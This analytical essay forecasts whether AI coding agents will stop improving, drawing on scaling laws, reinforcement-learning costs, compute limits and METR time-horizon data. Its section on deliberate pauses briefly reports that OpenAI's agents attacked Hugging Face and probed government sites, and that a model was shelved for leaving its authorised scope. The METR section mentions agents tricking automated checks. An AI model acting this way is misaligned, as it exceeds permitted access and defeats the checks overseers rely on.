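# Whether AI coding progress will stall in the next one to two years

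## The claim that coding models will barely improve, and what a stall would mean

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and respond to the results until it judges a programming task done. People disagree about how much such agents will improve over the next year or two. Some think they already write code about as well as they will for a while. If they are right, progress will stall, meaning that the best agents will improve little over 12 to 24 months on a fixed set of coding tasks they have not yet mastered.

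This prediction usually appears as a premise, often an unstated one, in arguments about what to build or what to learn. The dispute over the web framework React is a good example.

### The case of React

A framework is a library that fixes the structure of an application. A browser holds a web page as a tree of elements, and code has to update that tree whenever the underlying data change. A developer who uses React describes what the page should look like for any given data, and React updates the tree to match. Vue, Svelte, Solid and Angular do much the same job under different rules, so moving an application from one to another means rewriting a good part of it.

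In 2024 Paul Kinlan, who leads developer relations for Google's Chrome browser, asked in *Will we care about frameworks in the future?* whether anyone would need frameworks once agents wrote all the code. He had watched an agent build working applications with almost no framework, repeating the same logic on screen after screen. A year later he decided he had been wrong, at least about the timing. In *dead framework theory*, published in his newsletter AI Focus, he argues that React has become the platform and that any new framework will fail from the start.

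The argument depends on two feedback loops. In the first, React already dominates the web, so models trained on the web produce it by default, and the resulting sites become training data for later models. The second involves developer tools. Replit and Bolt, which build applications from written requests, include a standing instruction to use React because it is what most web developers know how to maintain. This leads to more React sites, which increase demand for tools that produce React.

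Every model has a training cutoff, and its training data includes nothing published after that date. Kinlan estimates that a new framework takes at least 12 to 18 months to enter the training data. That fits the dates in Vale.Rocks' *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption* (2025), which reports that in February 2025 Anthropic's latest models had a cutoff of April 2024 and most of OpenAI's latest had cutoffs in late 2023. Kinlan estimates that developers put up another ten million React sites in the meantime. The new framework's makers must also persuade tool vendors to change their instructions, and they need a collection of add-on libraries that takes years to build. In a small but convincing example of the lag, Kinlan asked Claude for a Chrome extension that used the browser's built-in language model, and Claude wrote code that called an interface six months out of date.

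The essay's conclusion is stronger than its data support. BuiltWith, a service that detects which software sites use, counted more than 13 million new React sites in twelve months outside the top million. HTTP Archive, which covers only sites with real traffic, showed React flat at about 1.2 million. Kinlan reports both counts, warns that many of BuiltWith's sites may be parked domains, and says that the parallel growth of React and AI usage does not prove a causal link. A later count shows React to be less dominant than "React has become the platform" suggests. Amplifying's *Frameworks* (2026) previews data from August 2026. Of the agent work it could assign to one of 21 frameworks, 19% used Next.js, which builds on React, and 16% used plain React. Only 6.8% of the code changes in its sample matched any framework.

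In an online discussion of the essay, one programmer objected that its argument seems to depend on models staying the same as they are today. Another reported that Codex handled fritz2, a framework with perhaps a handful of active users, about as well as it handled React. Kinlan partly agreed, saying that a model has examples to follow in an existing codebase and that he saw the big difference in projects that start from nothing.

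By March 2026 the objection had more support. Willison (2026), in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, says that models certainly did favour well-known tools a couple of years earlier, but that he is no longer sure they do. He gets excellent results when he has agents read the help text of tools he has only just written. This is one experienced developer's impression, and others are more guarded. addyo, in *How Good Is AI at Coding React (Really)?*, finds models "noticeably shakier" away from the usual React stack and advises anyone who works there to supply documentation and stricter constraints. A separate empirical literature examines how far documentation can substitute for training data. The large stock of React code also includes a great deal of old code, a point in favour of newer frameworks that Kinlan leaves out. Carniato, in *JavaScript Frameworks*, wonders whether a smaller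 but better set of examples might at some point be more useful than a larger one.

Still, all of this concerns only the training loop. Even a flawless model will produce React if its instructions are to use React. Vale.Rocks gives an example from early 2025. When asked for something in Svelte, Claude's chat interface offered a React version because its preview window could display React but not Svelte. The model would still write Svelte code for use elsewhere. Willison likewise distinguishes what agents can use from what they pick unprompted. He cites a study in which Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati prompted Claude Code more than 2,000 times and found strong favourites, including a set of React components. Developers' habits and the supply of libraries don't depend on model ability either. In *Escape Velocity*, Odell points out that Solid and Qwik had offered a finer-grained way of updating pages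 for years while React's team was still prototyping one, yet React kept its lead.

Kinlan does not believe in a permanent stall either. He limits his forecast to the short and medium term, and to a world in which people still have to maintain code. In the long run he expects models to improve until users can change a site by describing what they want, and it no longer matters whether the site uses React. Bien, in *With LLMs Web Frameworks Become Irrelevant*, thinks that point has already come, since an agent gains nothing from abstractions meant for human readers. Matt Webb, whom Willison (2026) quotes, takes nearly the opposite view and wants good libraries at the bottom of the stack because he looks at the code less. Better models could also loosen React's hold by making a wrong choice easy to undo. Willison describes a company that agents led towards React even as they weakened the lock-in.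 It used them to rewrite its iPhone and Android apps in React Native, React's counterpart for phones, and felt free to do so because it could always port them back.

### What a coding agent does

Several of these replies depend on the agent being able to read things and check its work. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this process into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. For example, given the request for a "like" button in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent reads the existing code to see how buttons look in the application and where the application stores data. It then edits the files and runs the tests. If a test fails, the model reads the error message and the agent tries again. The agent stops when the model judges that the button works or that it needs more information from the user.

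The model does only part of this. It takes in text and returns text, including requests for actions such as opening a file or running a command. Other software, called the harness, carries out those requests and returns the results to the model. The harness also gives the model its tools, its instructions and any memory it has. A long session produces more text than the model can take into account at once (its context window), so the harness has to limit what it passes to the model.

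A coding agent's model and harness can change separately. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the harness of OpenAI's command-line agent can work with any model behind a compatible interface. A forecast about models therefore doesn't settle how coding agents will do. If every company froze its models tomorrow, agents could still get better at finding the right documentation or testing a page in a real browser. It is also hard to tell how much of a past gain came from the model. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, dates a turning point in AI programming to November 2025 and credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". Most users never hold the harness fixed, so they can't tell whether the models themselves have stalled.

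### Four different predictions

"Models will not improve much" can mean at least four things, and different observations would refute them.

- The best systems stop gaining. One clear gain within the period, on a fixed set of tasks that the systems had not yet mastered, refutes this.
- The best systems gain more slowly than before. A single gain is no answer to this. It takes two measurements of the *rate*, on the same yardstick, with the later rate at least as high as the earlier one.
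- Systems gain on tests but not in use. The refutation is a rising success rate on work that people needed done anyway, judged by whether they could use the result.
- Systems gain in the laboratory, but companies do not release them. A public release that performs as well as the laboratory's internal system refutes this.

Predictions that progress will stop have a poor record so far. In November 2024, Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* reported a growing belief in Silicon Valley that large models were levelling off, a view that the critic Gary Marcus shared and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman rejected. On 13 November 2025, the newsletter Sloth Bytes, in *AI killed frameworks* (2025), called OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 "basically the same thing" as its predecessor. Opus 4.5 came out later that month. The researcher Andrej Karpathy later wrote,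 with some caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). These are impressions, but they suggest that a dull release is weak evidence of a plateau.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. This is evidence against a complete stall at OpenAI during those months, and against the idea that gains show up only on tests. But OpenAI is evaluating its own products, and the mix of tasks may have shifted as researchers learned what agents do well. The estimate also doesn't distinguish better models from better harnesses.

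A slowdown is harder to establish, and people easily mistake it for a stall. Progress is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. If the horizon's doubling time stretched from four months to eight, progress would be half as fast, but the horizon would still double three times in two years. A system that began with one-hour tasks would then manage eight-hour tasks, compared with 64-hour tasks at the old pace. Someone who expected 64 hours would be disappointed, even though the horizon had grown eightfold.

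In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares OpenAI's internal data with forecasts that extend the time-horizon measurements of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He finds that success on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. This is a serious objection to the forecasts, but it doesn't show that progress on real work stopped, and Naam himself calls the capabilities impressive.

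The evidence on releases is indirect. Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to many different models, found that its customers take up new models within days. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September 2026, drew more spending than any other model on Vercel's service in October. These data cover only Vercel's customers and can't show how much AI companies hold back from release.

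All four predictions also need a test on which later models can still score higher. In February 2025, Vale.Rocks asked four chatbots three times each to make a web app of any kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered a small application with a working preview every time (a mood tracker, a reading list and a to-do list). As a test of whether a model can deliver a simple app, that is three out of three. No later model can beat that score, so a chart of the results would stay flat even if models kept improving. Yet Birchtree's *The data has changed* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got even tiny tasks in the writer's real projects right only about 40% of the time. A year later, the writer was giving Opus 4.6 entire features to build and put its success at 90%. These percentages are rough, and the writer had changed harness as well as model, but even if both figures were far off, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still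 had a lot of room to improve when it got a perfect score on simple apps.

The four predictions support React's lock-in to different degrees. The training loop will hold for two years only if the systems available to developers stay poor at frameworks missing from their training data. That might happen if progress stopped completely or if companies kept their better models to themselves. A slowdown probably wouldn't be enough, if Willison's experience in March 2026 is at all typical, because the agents available that spring could already work with tools missing from their training data. The loop that runs through vendors' default instructions could continue whether or not any of the four predictions comes true.

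## The case that the sources of improvement are running out

Coding agents have improved because companies spent more on training and running models, and because researchers got more out of the same spending. Anyone who expects the gains to end within two years has to explain what will run out, and how soon.

Some people who take a stall seriously don't claim to know whether it will happen. The researcher Nicholas Carlini published *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic. He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most cognitive work within three to five years, or if they were only cheaper and somewhat better after five. He knew of no law that rules out further progress in language models the way physics rules out building a tower to the moon, and he had watched them do several things he once thought they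 couldn't. He still believed that some limit would get in the way, but had "no earthly idea" which. His candidates included data, compute, money, and the chance that reinforcement learning was a one-off trick. Others have since made more definite claims about each of these.

### Bigger models and more text

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and code. Its results follow an empirical regularity called a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to them:

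L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that scaling can remove.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found errors in the original fit and re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. If N and D both increase tenfold, the first reducible term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3478, or about 2.2, and the second by 10^0.3658, or about 2.3, so their sum falls by roughly 56%.

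That sounds like a lot, but compute grows roughly with N times D, so the step costs a hundred times as much. The reducible part is also small to begin with. Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on their own recommendations, with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens of text for each. The formula puts its loss at 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible. A hundred times the compute brings the total down to 1.886, a drop of about 4%. The next hundredfold would remove less than half as much again. (The constants in the original paper give a fall in reducible loss of about 50% instead of 56%, so the correction hardly changes the picture.)

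Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a starker figure on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he said that halving the remaining error takes a million times the compute. His figure differs from the 56% because he applies a simple power law to the whole loss, with no floor. Under the re-estimated formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss.

Projecting these curves forward is risky, whether the forecast is optimistic or pessimistic. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard one. When those curves were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from sloppy fitting, but in a test on artificial data, two fits that were both within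 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. A company planning a very large run therefore can't be sure how much it will lower the loss, and a sceptic can't use the same curves to prove that the run will disappoint.

Loss also doesn't determine how many tasks a coding agent will finish. It is an average over every token, and a program can hinge on a few of them. Suppose a task involves 100 decisions and one wrong decision ruins it. An agent that gets each decision right 99% of the time completes 37% of such tasks, and at 99.5% it completes 61%. The same small drop in loss could produce that whole gain if it fell on the decisions, or none of it if it fell on the wording of comments. (Real agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which this calculation ignores.)

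The empirical evidence is just as mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance followed a clean trend from pre-training loss only 39% of the time. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging finding that loss tracked capability across changes in model size and architecture, as long as the pre-training data stayed the same. Companies have good reason to change their data between models, so this finding is not much help in forecasting the capability of commercial products.

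OpenAI's GPT-4.5 illustrates the gap between loss and usefulness. Its technical gains matched the scaling laws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but OpenAI still discontinued it. Cal Newport builds a broader argument on such disappointments in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, written in August 2025, two weeks after the release of GPT-5. He asks whether current AI is "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He argues that larger pre-training runs produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 but then stopped producing comparable gains, so companies turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. He expected post-training to yield better products but no more large leaps.

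Newport's diagnosis of pre-training has proved more accurate than his forecast for post-training, at least for code. Many programmers report a turning point in November 2025, three months after his essay. Better harnesses partly explain it, but Newport's argument implied that a change of that size was unlikely from any source.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* goes further. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on the later essay, relays her main examples. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many, and she finds the same pattern across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. This is closer to evidence against a stall, though people sometimes cite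 it as evidence for one, because a small new model can only beat a large old one if developers improved something other than size. According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary of her later essay, Hooker expects further progress from inference compute, synthetic data and better interfaces.

Over the next two years, gains from pre-training will probably be small and expensive. A company that managed to use ten times its present training compute could expect to cut reducible loss by about a third. That would still be progress, and pre-training was not the main source of recent gains in coding anyway.

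### Running out of text

The scaling law assumes that D can keep growing along with N, but the supply of human-written text is limited. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. News Anyway puts the stock of good public text at 10 to 50 trillion tokens and, citing research by Villalobos and colleagues, expects it to run out between 2026 and 2028. The article discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote it, so its numbers deserve little weight beyond their order of magnitude. If they are about right, the stock allowed one tenfold increase over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, to 14 trillion, but a second would need 140 trillion, far more than the estimate.

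Predicted dates for running out of training text have slipped before. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) mentions a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, but models kept improving after that. What counts as high-quality is a judgement, and a looser standard increases the supply. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, although according to the paper this can change the scaling law itself.

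The more important reply is that models can produce training data. Carlini describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made its r1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems, checking the answers, and training that model to do more of whatever had led to correct ones. This isn't circular, because checking the answers adds information the model didn't have. Code suits the method well because compilers reject programs that don't build, test suites reject many that do the wrong thing, and every session of a coding agent leaves a record of which edits worked.

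The training loop in Kinlan's argument runs on published websites, and React will dominate those for years. But a company that wanted its model to be good at Solid could have the model write Solid programs, run them and learn from the ones that passed, without waiting for people to publish ten million Solid sites. Whether any company would do this for a framework with few users depends on the commercial return.

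A shortage of text should therefore slow progress first in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. It looks like a weak reason to expect progress in coding to stall by 2028.

### What reinforcement learning costs

DeepSeek's method is an example of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward when its work passes an automatic check. Ord says in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that this approach took over in late 2024, when the growth of pre-training had stalled. He argues that it will run out too, in which case coding agents would lose the source of improvement that suits them best. His is the most careful argument available for a slowdown.

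Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, starts from two graphs that OpenAI released with o1, its first model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Both graphs show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. In one, OpenAI increased the compute used for reinforcement learning. In the other, it increased the inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task.

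1. A hundred times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. A hundred times the reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.
2. The second line is about half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would therefore take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute. A later OpenAI graph roughly agrees, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
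3. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Other researchers estimate that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten, it would take about 1,000,000 times more.

Companies could afford such poor returns only because they started out spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning (RL). If pre-training costs 1 unit and RL costs 0.01, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.10. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were probably close to that point. He expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

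He later discussed timing with Toby Tremlett in an online discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). He wrote in February 2026 that companies could probably scale up reinforcement learning tenfold before it matched pre-training, and afford another tenfold increase after that. He therefore expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Together, the two increases make a factor of 100, the same scale-up that took o1 from 33% to 66%. So even on the pessimistic reading, there was still room in February for a gain of that size before companies ran short of money.

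*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, disputes Ord's estimate of the slope. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, so Ord had to infer the scale from a handful of points. Better training methods can also steepen the line. Epoch AI points to a study in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of a common one, though at much smaller scale. If the same were true of the largest models, Ord's 10,000 would shrink to about 100, and his million to about a thousand. That is a large assumption. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a blog review of one such recipe, notes that the evidence for the recipe comes from a single mathematics dataset and mostly from one small model. Neither side has published curves for coding at full scale.

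Ord's one comparison involving software uses SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, on which o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. He would expect that gap if GPT-5 had been trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. But he inferred the tenfold figure from the pattern, so the comparison is consistent with his rule and doesn't independently test it.

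He also argues that reinforcement learning improves only those skills that a check can reward and that companies care enough to train, so scores on such tasks overstate progress elsewhere. This objection is weaker for coding than usual, since programmers have spent decades writing automatic tests, but it still applies. A test can show that a button saves a record, but it is much harder to test whether the next developer will understand the code. Porting an application is easier to check, because the new version can be compared with the original.

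If Ord is right about the slope, coding agents should keep improving through 2026 and then improve more slowly, with the remaining gains concentrated on work that has good tests. He doesn't predict that progress will stop. In the same discussion, he estimated that the boost from scaling would roughly halve, and he acknowledged that some new method might replace the old ones.

### Paying for longer work

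Reinforcement learning also taught models to use much longer chains of reasoning, which cost money every time the model runs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord calculates what an agent costs per hour of human work it replaces by dividing the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need.

His data come from a graph of cost against task length by the evaluator METR. It shows a human software engineer costing about $120 an hour. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. It also fails half the time at that length, so if a user can spot the failures and tries again, the cost per finished task doubles.

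If this pattern continues, published time horizons will increasingly describe work that an agent can do but few customers would pay for. Ord calls his evidence moderate and notes that the graph covers few models, that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high, and that he compared models with one another without plotting cost against release date.

Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are expensive at first but argues that they don't stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Overall, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor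 of five to ten each year. At that rate, o3's $350 an hour would become $35 to $70 within a year, well below the engineer's wage.

Costs may not keep falling at this rate for difficult agent work. Some of the saving comes from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and Epoch AI concedes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Still, the disagreement is mostly about how long most customers will have to wait to afford what the best systems can do. If costs keep falling, the wait is perhaps a year or two. Someone on a fixed subscription could see little change for a while even as the best results available at any price kept improving. A forecast about "the best systems" therefore has to specify how much each attempt may cost.

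### Chips, power, money and choice

Using his own figures, Ord works out what a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute over Grok 4 would take. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips in one data centre. The company would have to replace every chip with five new data centres of the same size and use five years' worth of the world's electricity on training. Nobody plans to do this, but the scale shows why the next GPT-sized step can't come from reinforcement learning compute alone.

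Much smaller increases may also slow down. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that when projects cost hundreds of billions of dollars and returns are uncertain, investors will build in stages and see what each stage earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer from the first decision to a finished product. News Anyway reports that about half of the data centres planned for 2026 face delays or cancellation because of shortages of electrical components and grid capacity. This is the Claude-written article cited earlier, but if the figure is even roughly right, some of the compute that companies have announced will arrive late.

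Funding can fall quickly after a period of rapid growth. Carlini gives the example of the American space programme. In the seven years after NASA's creation in 1958, its share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold, and an observer in the mid-1960s might well have expected a base on the moon. Within five years the share had halved. The engineering still worked, but Congress had stopped paying for growth. Unlike NASA, AI companies have paying customers, so the comparison shows only that funding trends can reverse.

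A shortage of new chips would slow improvement over two years, but companies could keep training models on the chips they have. It would cause a stall only if every other source of improvement failed at the same time.

Companies can also pause training deliberately, and two did in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, with no date set, according to the Associated Press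 in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

These pauses matter more for coding agents than for most products. An agent learns to program by running commands and using tools, which is also how OpenAI's agents caused problems. A long pause would therefore block the kind of training that has helped coding most. If companies kept training but withheld the results, developers would see a stall even though progress continued inside the laboratories.

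The pauses completed so far have lasted weeks, while a stall as defined here lasts at least a year. One company's caution also hasn't stopped the others. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, days before OpenAI shelved its own model. The coding ability of publicly available models would stay flat until late 2027 only if all the leading companies held back at about the same time. A serious accident or a law could cause that, and neither could be predicted from scaling curves.

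### The counterforce

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because it is unclear what to count. Distillation reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model, but the developers of the best model have nothing better to copy. The low end is therefore the safer assumption for a forecast about the best systems.

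Even the low end makes a complete stall hard to defend. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, combines a threefold yearly gain from algorithms with a 1.4-fold gain from hardware, for a combined gain of 4.2-fold a year, or almost 18-fold over two years, even if spending stays flat. That two-year gain would cut reducible loss by about 40% under the pre-training formula, and would raise a score in the middle of the AIME range by about 20 points under Ord's own slope for reinforcement learning. The LessWrong contributor expects "immense growth in capabilities" from this. A 20-point gain on a test is not immense, but it is much too large to call a stall.

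Two doubts remain about this calculation. The first is that it treats efficiency as if it applied equally to every kind of training, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined thousands of openly available models and estimated the score that the best of them reach for a given amount of pre-training compute. Across successive periods up to March 2025, that score barely moved on four of six tests, most of which depend on knowledge or general reasoning, but it kept rising on hard mathematics. The study has no coding test, but code resembles mathematics in that a program can check the answer. Better methods may therefore bring real gains, but mainly on work that can be checked.

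The other doubt is that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. If the supply of compute tightened for long enough, efficiency gains would probably slow too, though AI systems that help with the research may speed them up.

### Which limits could bite by late 2028

Reinforcement learning is the most likely technical cause of a slowdown in coding. Ord's dates fall within the next one to two years, and his cost argument requires only that companies run out of cheap ways to scale up this training. His argument is weakest on the slope, which he took from two unlabelled graphs of mathematics scores. If coding follows the same slope, progress should be visibly slower in 2027 and 2028 than in 2025 and 2026. Spending limits would slow it further, mostly by delaying the largest training runs.

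Inference cost could become a limit sooner, but only for people on a budget, who would get each new ability a year or so after it first appeared. Companies have already shifted their effort in response to the text shortage and the weak returns to pre-training, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so neither problem is a good reason to expect a stall now.

The remaining limit, deliberate restraint, is the only one that could hold released coding ability flat for a whole year even if algorithmic progress continued. OpenAI has shown that a leading company will give up a planned release over safety, but a general stall would need its competitors to do the same and keep doing it.

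## The case that improvement will continue

Cheap reinforcement learning, money and training text may all run short by 2028, but no shortage has yet made measurements of coding ability level off. Those measurements are the main reason to expect more improvement, and the best known are METR's time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A test score of 60% is hard to translate into anything a user cares about. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) therefore proposed the time horizon instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

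1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow attempt from dominating. Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses estimates or times from quality checks.
2. An agent tries every task several times, and an automatic check passes or fails each attempt. METR staff also look for runs in which the agent tricked the check.
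3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer, to the agent's success rates.

METR (2026) gives the formula for that curve in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Slightly rearranged, it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which p reaches 0.8, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b). With h = 12 hours and b = 0.6, values close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only 71 minutes, while the predicted chance of success on a 24-hour task is still 40%. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the 50% horizon.

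The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's contractors also start each task without knowing the code, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

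### The series and its doubling times

METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January with an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table combines those figures with METR's later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
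| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves. The penalty made every curve a little too flat and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the table are somewhat too high. The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

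Even so, the horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, in just under three years. Estimates of its current growth rate depend on where the trend line starts. METR's fit to all models since 2019 gives a doubling time of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Its fit to models since 2023 gives 131 days, and its fit to models since 2024 gives 89. Many people use about four months as a compromise. The choice makes a large difference when projecting two years ahead from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026.

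| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in February 2027 | Growth in two years | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 206 hours | 295-fold | about 3,500 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 96 hours | 64-fold | 768 hours |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 44 hours | 13-fold | about 160 hours |

The fastest trend reaches tasks that would take a person nearly two years of full-time work, and the slowest reaches tasks that would take about four weeks. Progress would stall only if growth fell far below any rate recorded since 2019.

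The 89-day figure may partly reflect METR's change of tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper even though the models are the same. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of spending, which is much the same reason Ord gives.

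Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and climbs almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the early growth was easier to achieve.

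However, this doesn't explain the recent growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of one hour, was already past the easy part of the scale. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, so the time horizon doubled about every three months on the harder part.

Forecasters who know the data well have underestimated this pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, and METR's analysis supports her caution.

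### How precise the measurements are

METR's evidence is weakest for long tasks. Its January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. None of the tasks in the set takes longer than 30 hours. When METR compared estimates with measured times on other tasks, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. The essay *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the original set for having just 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models were improving during 2025.

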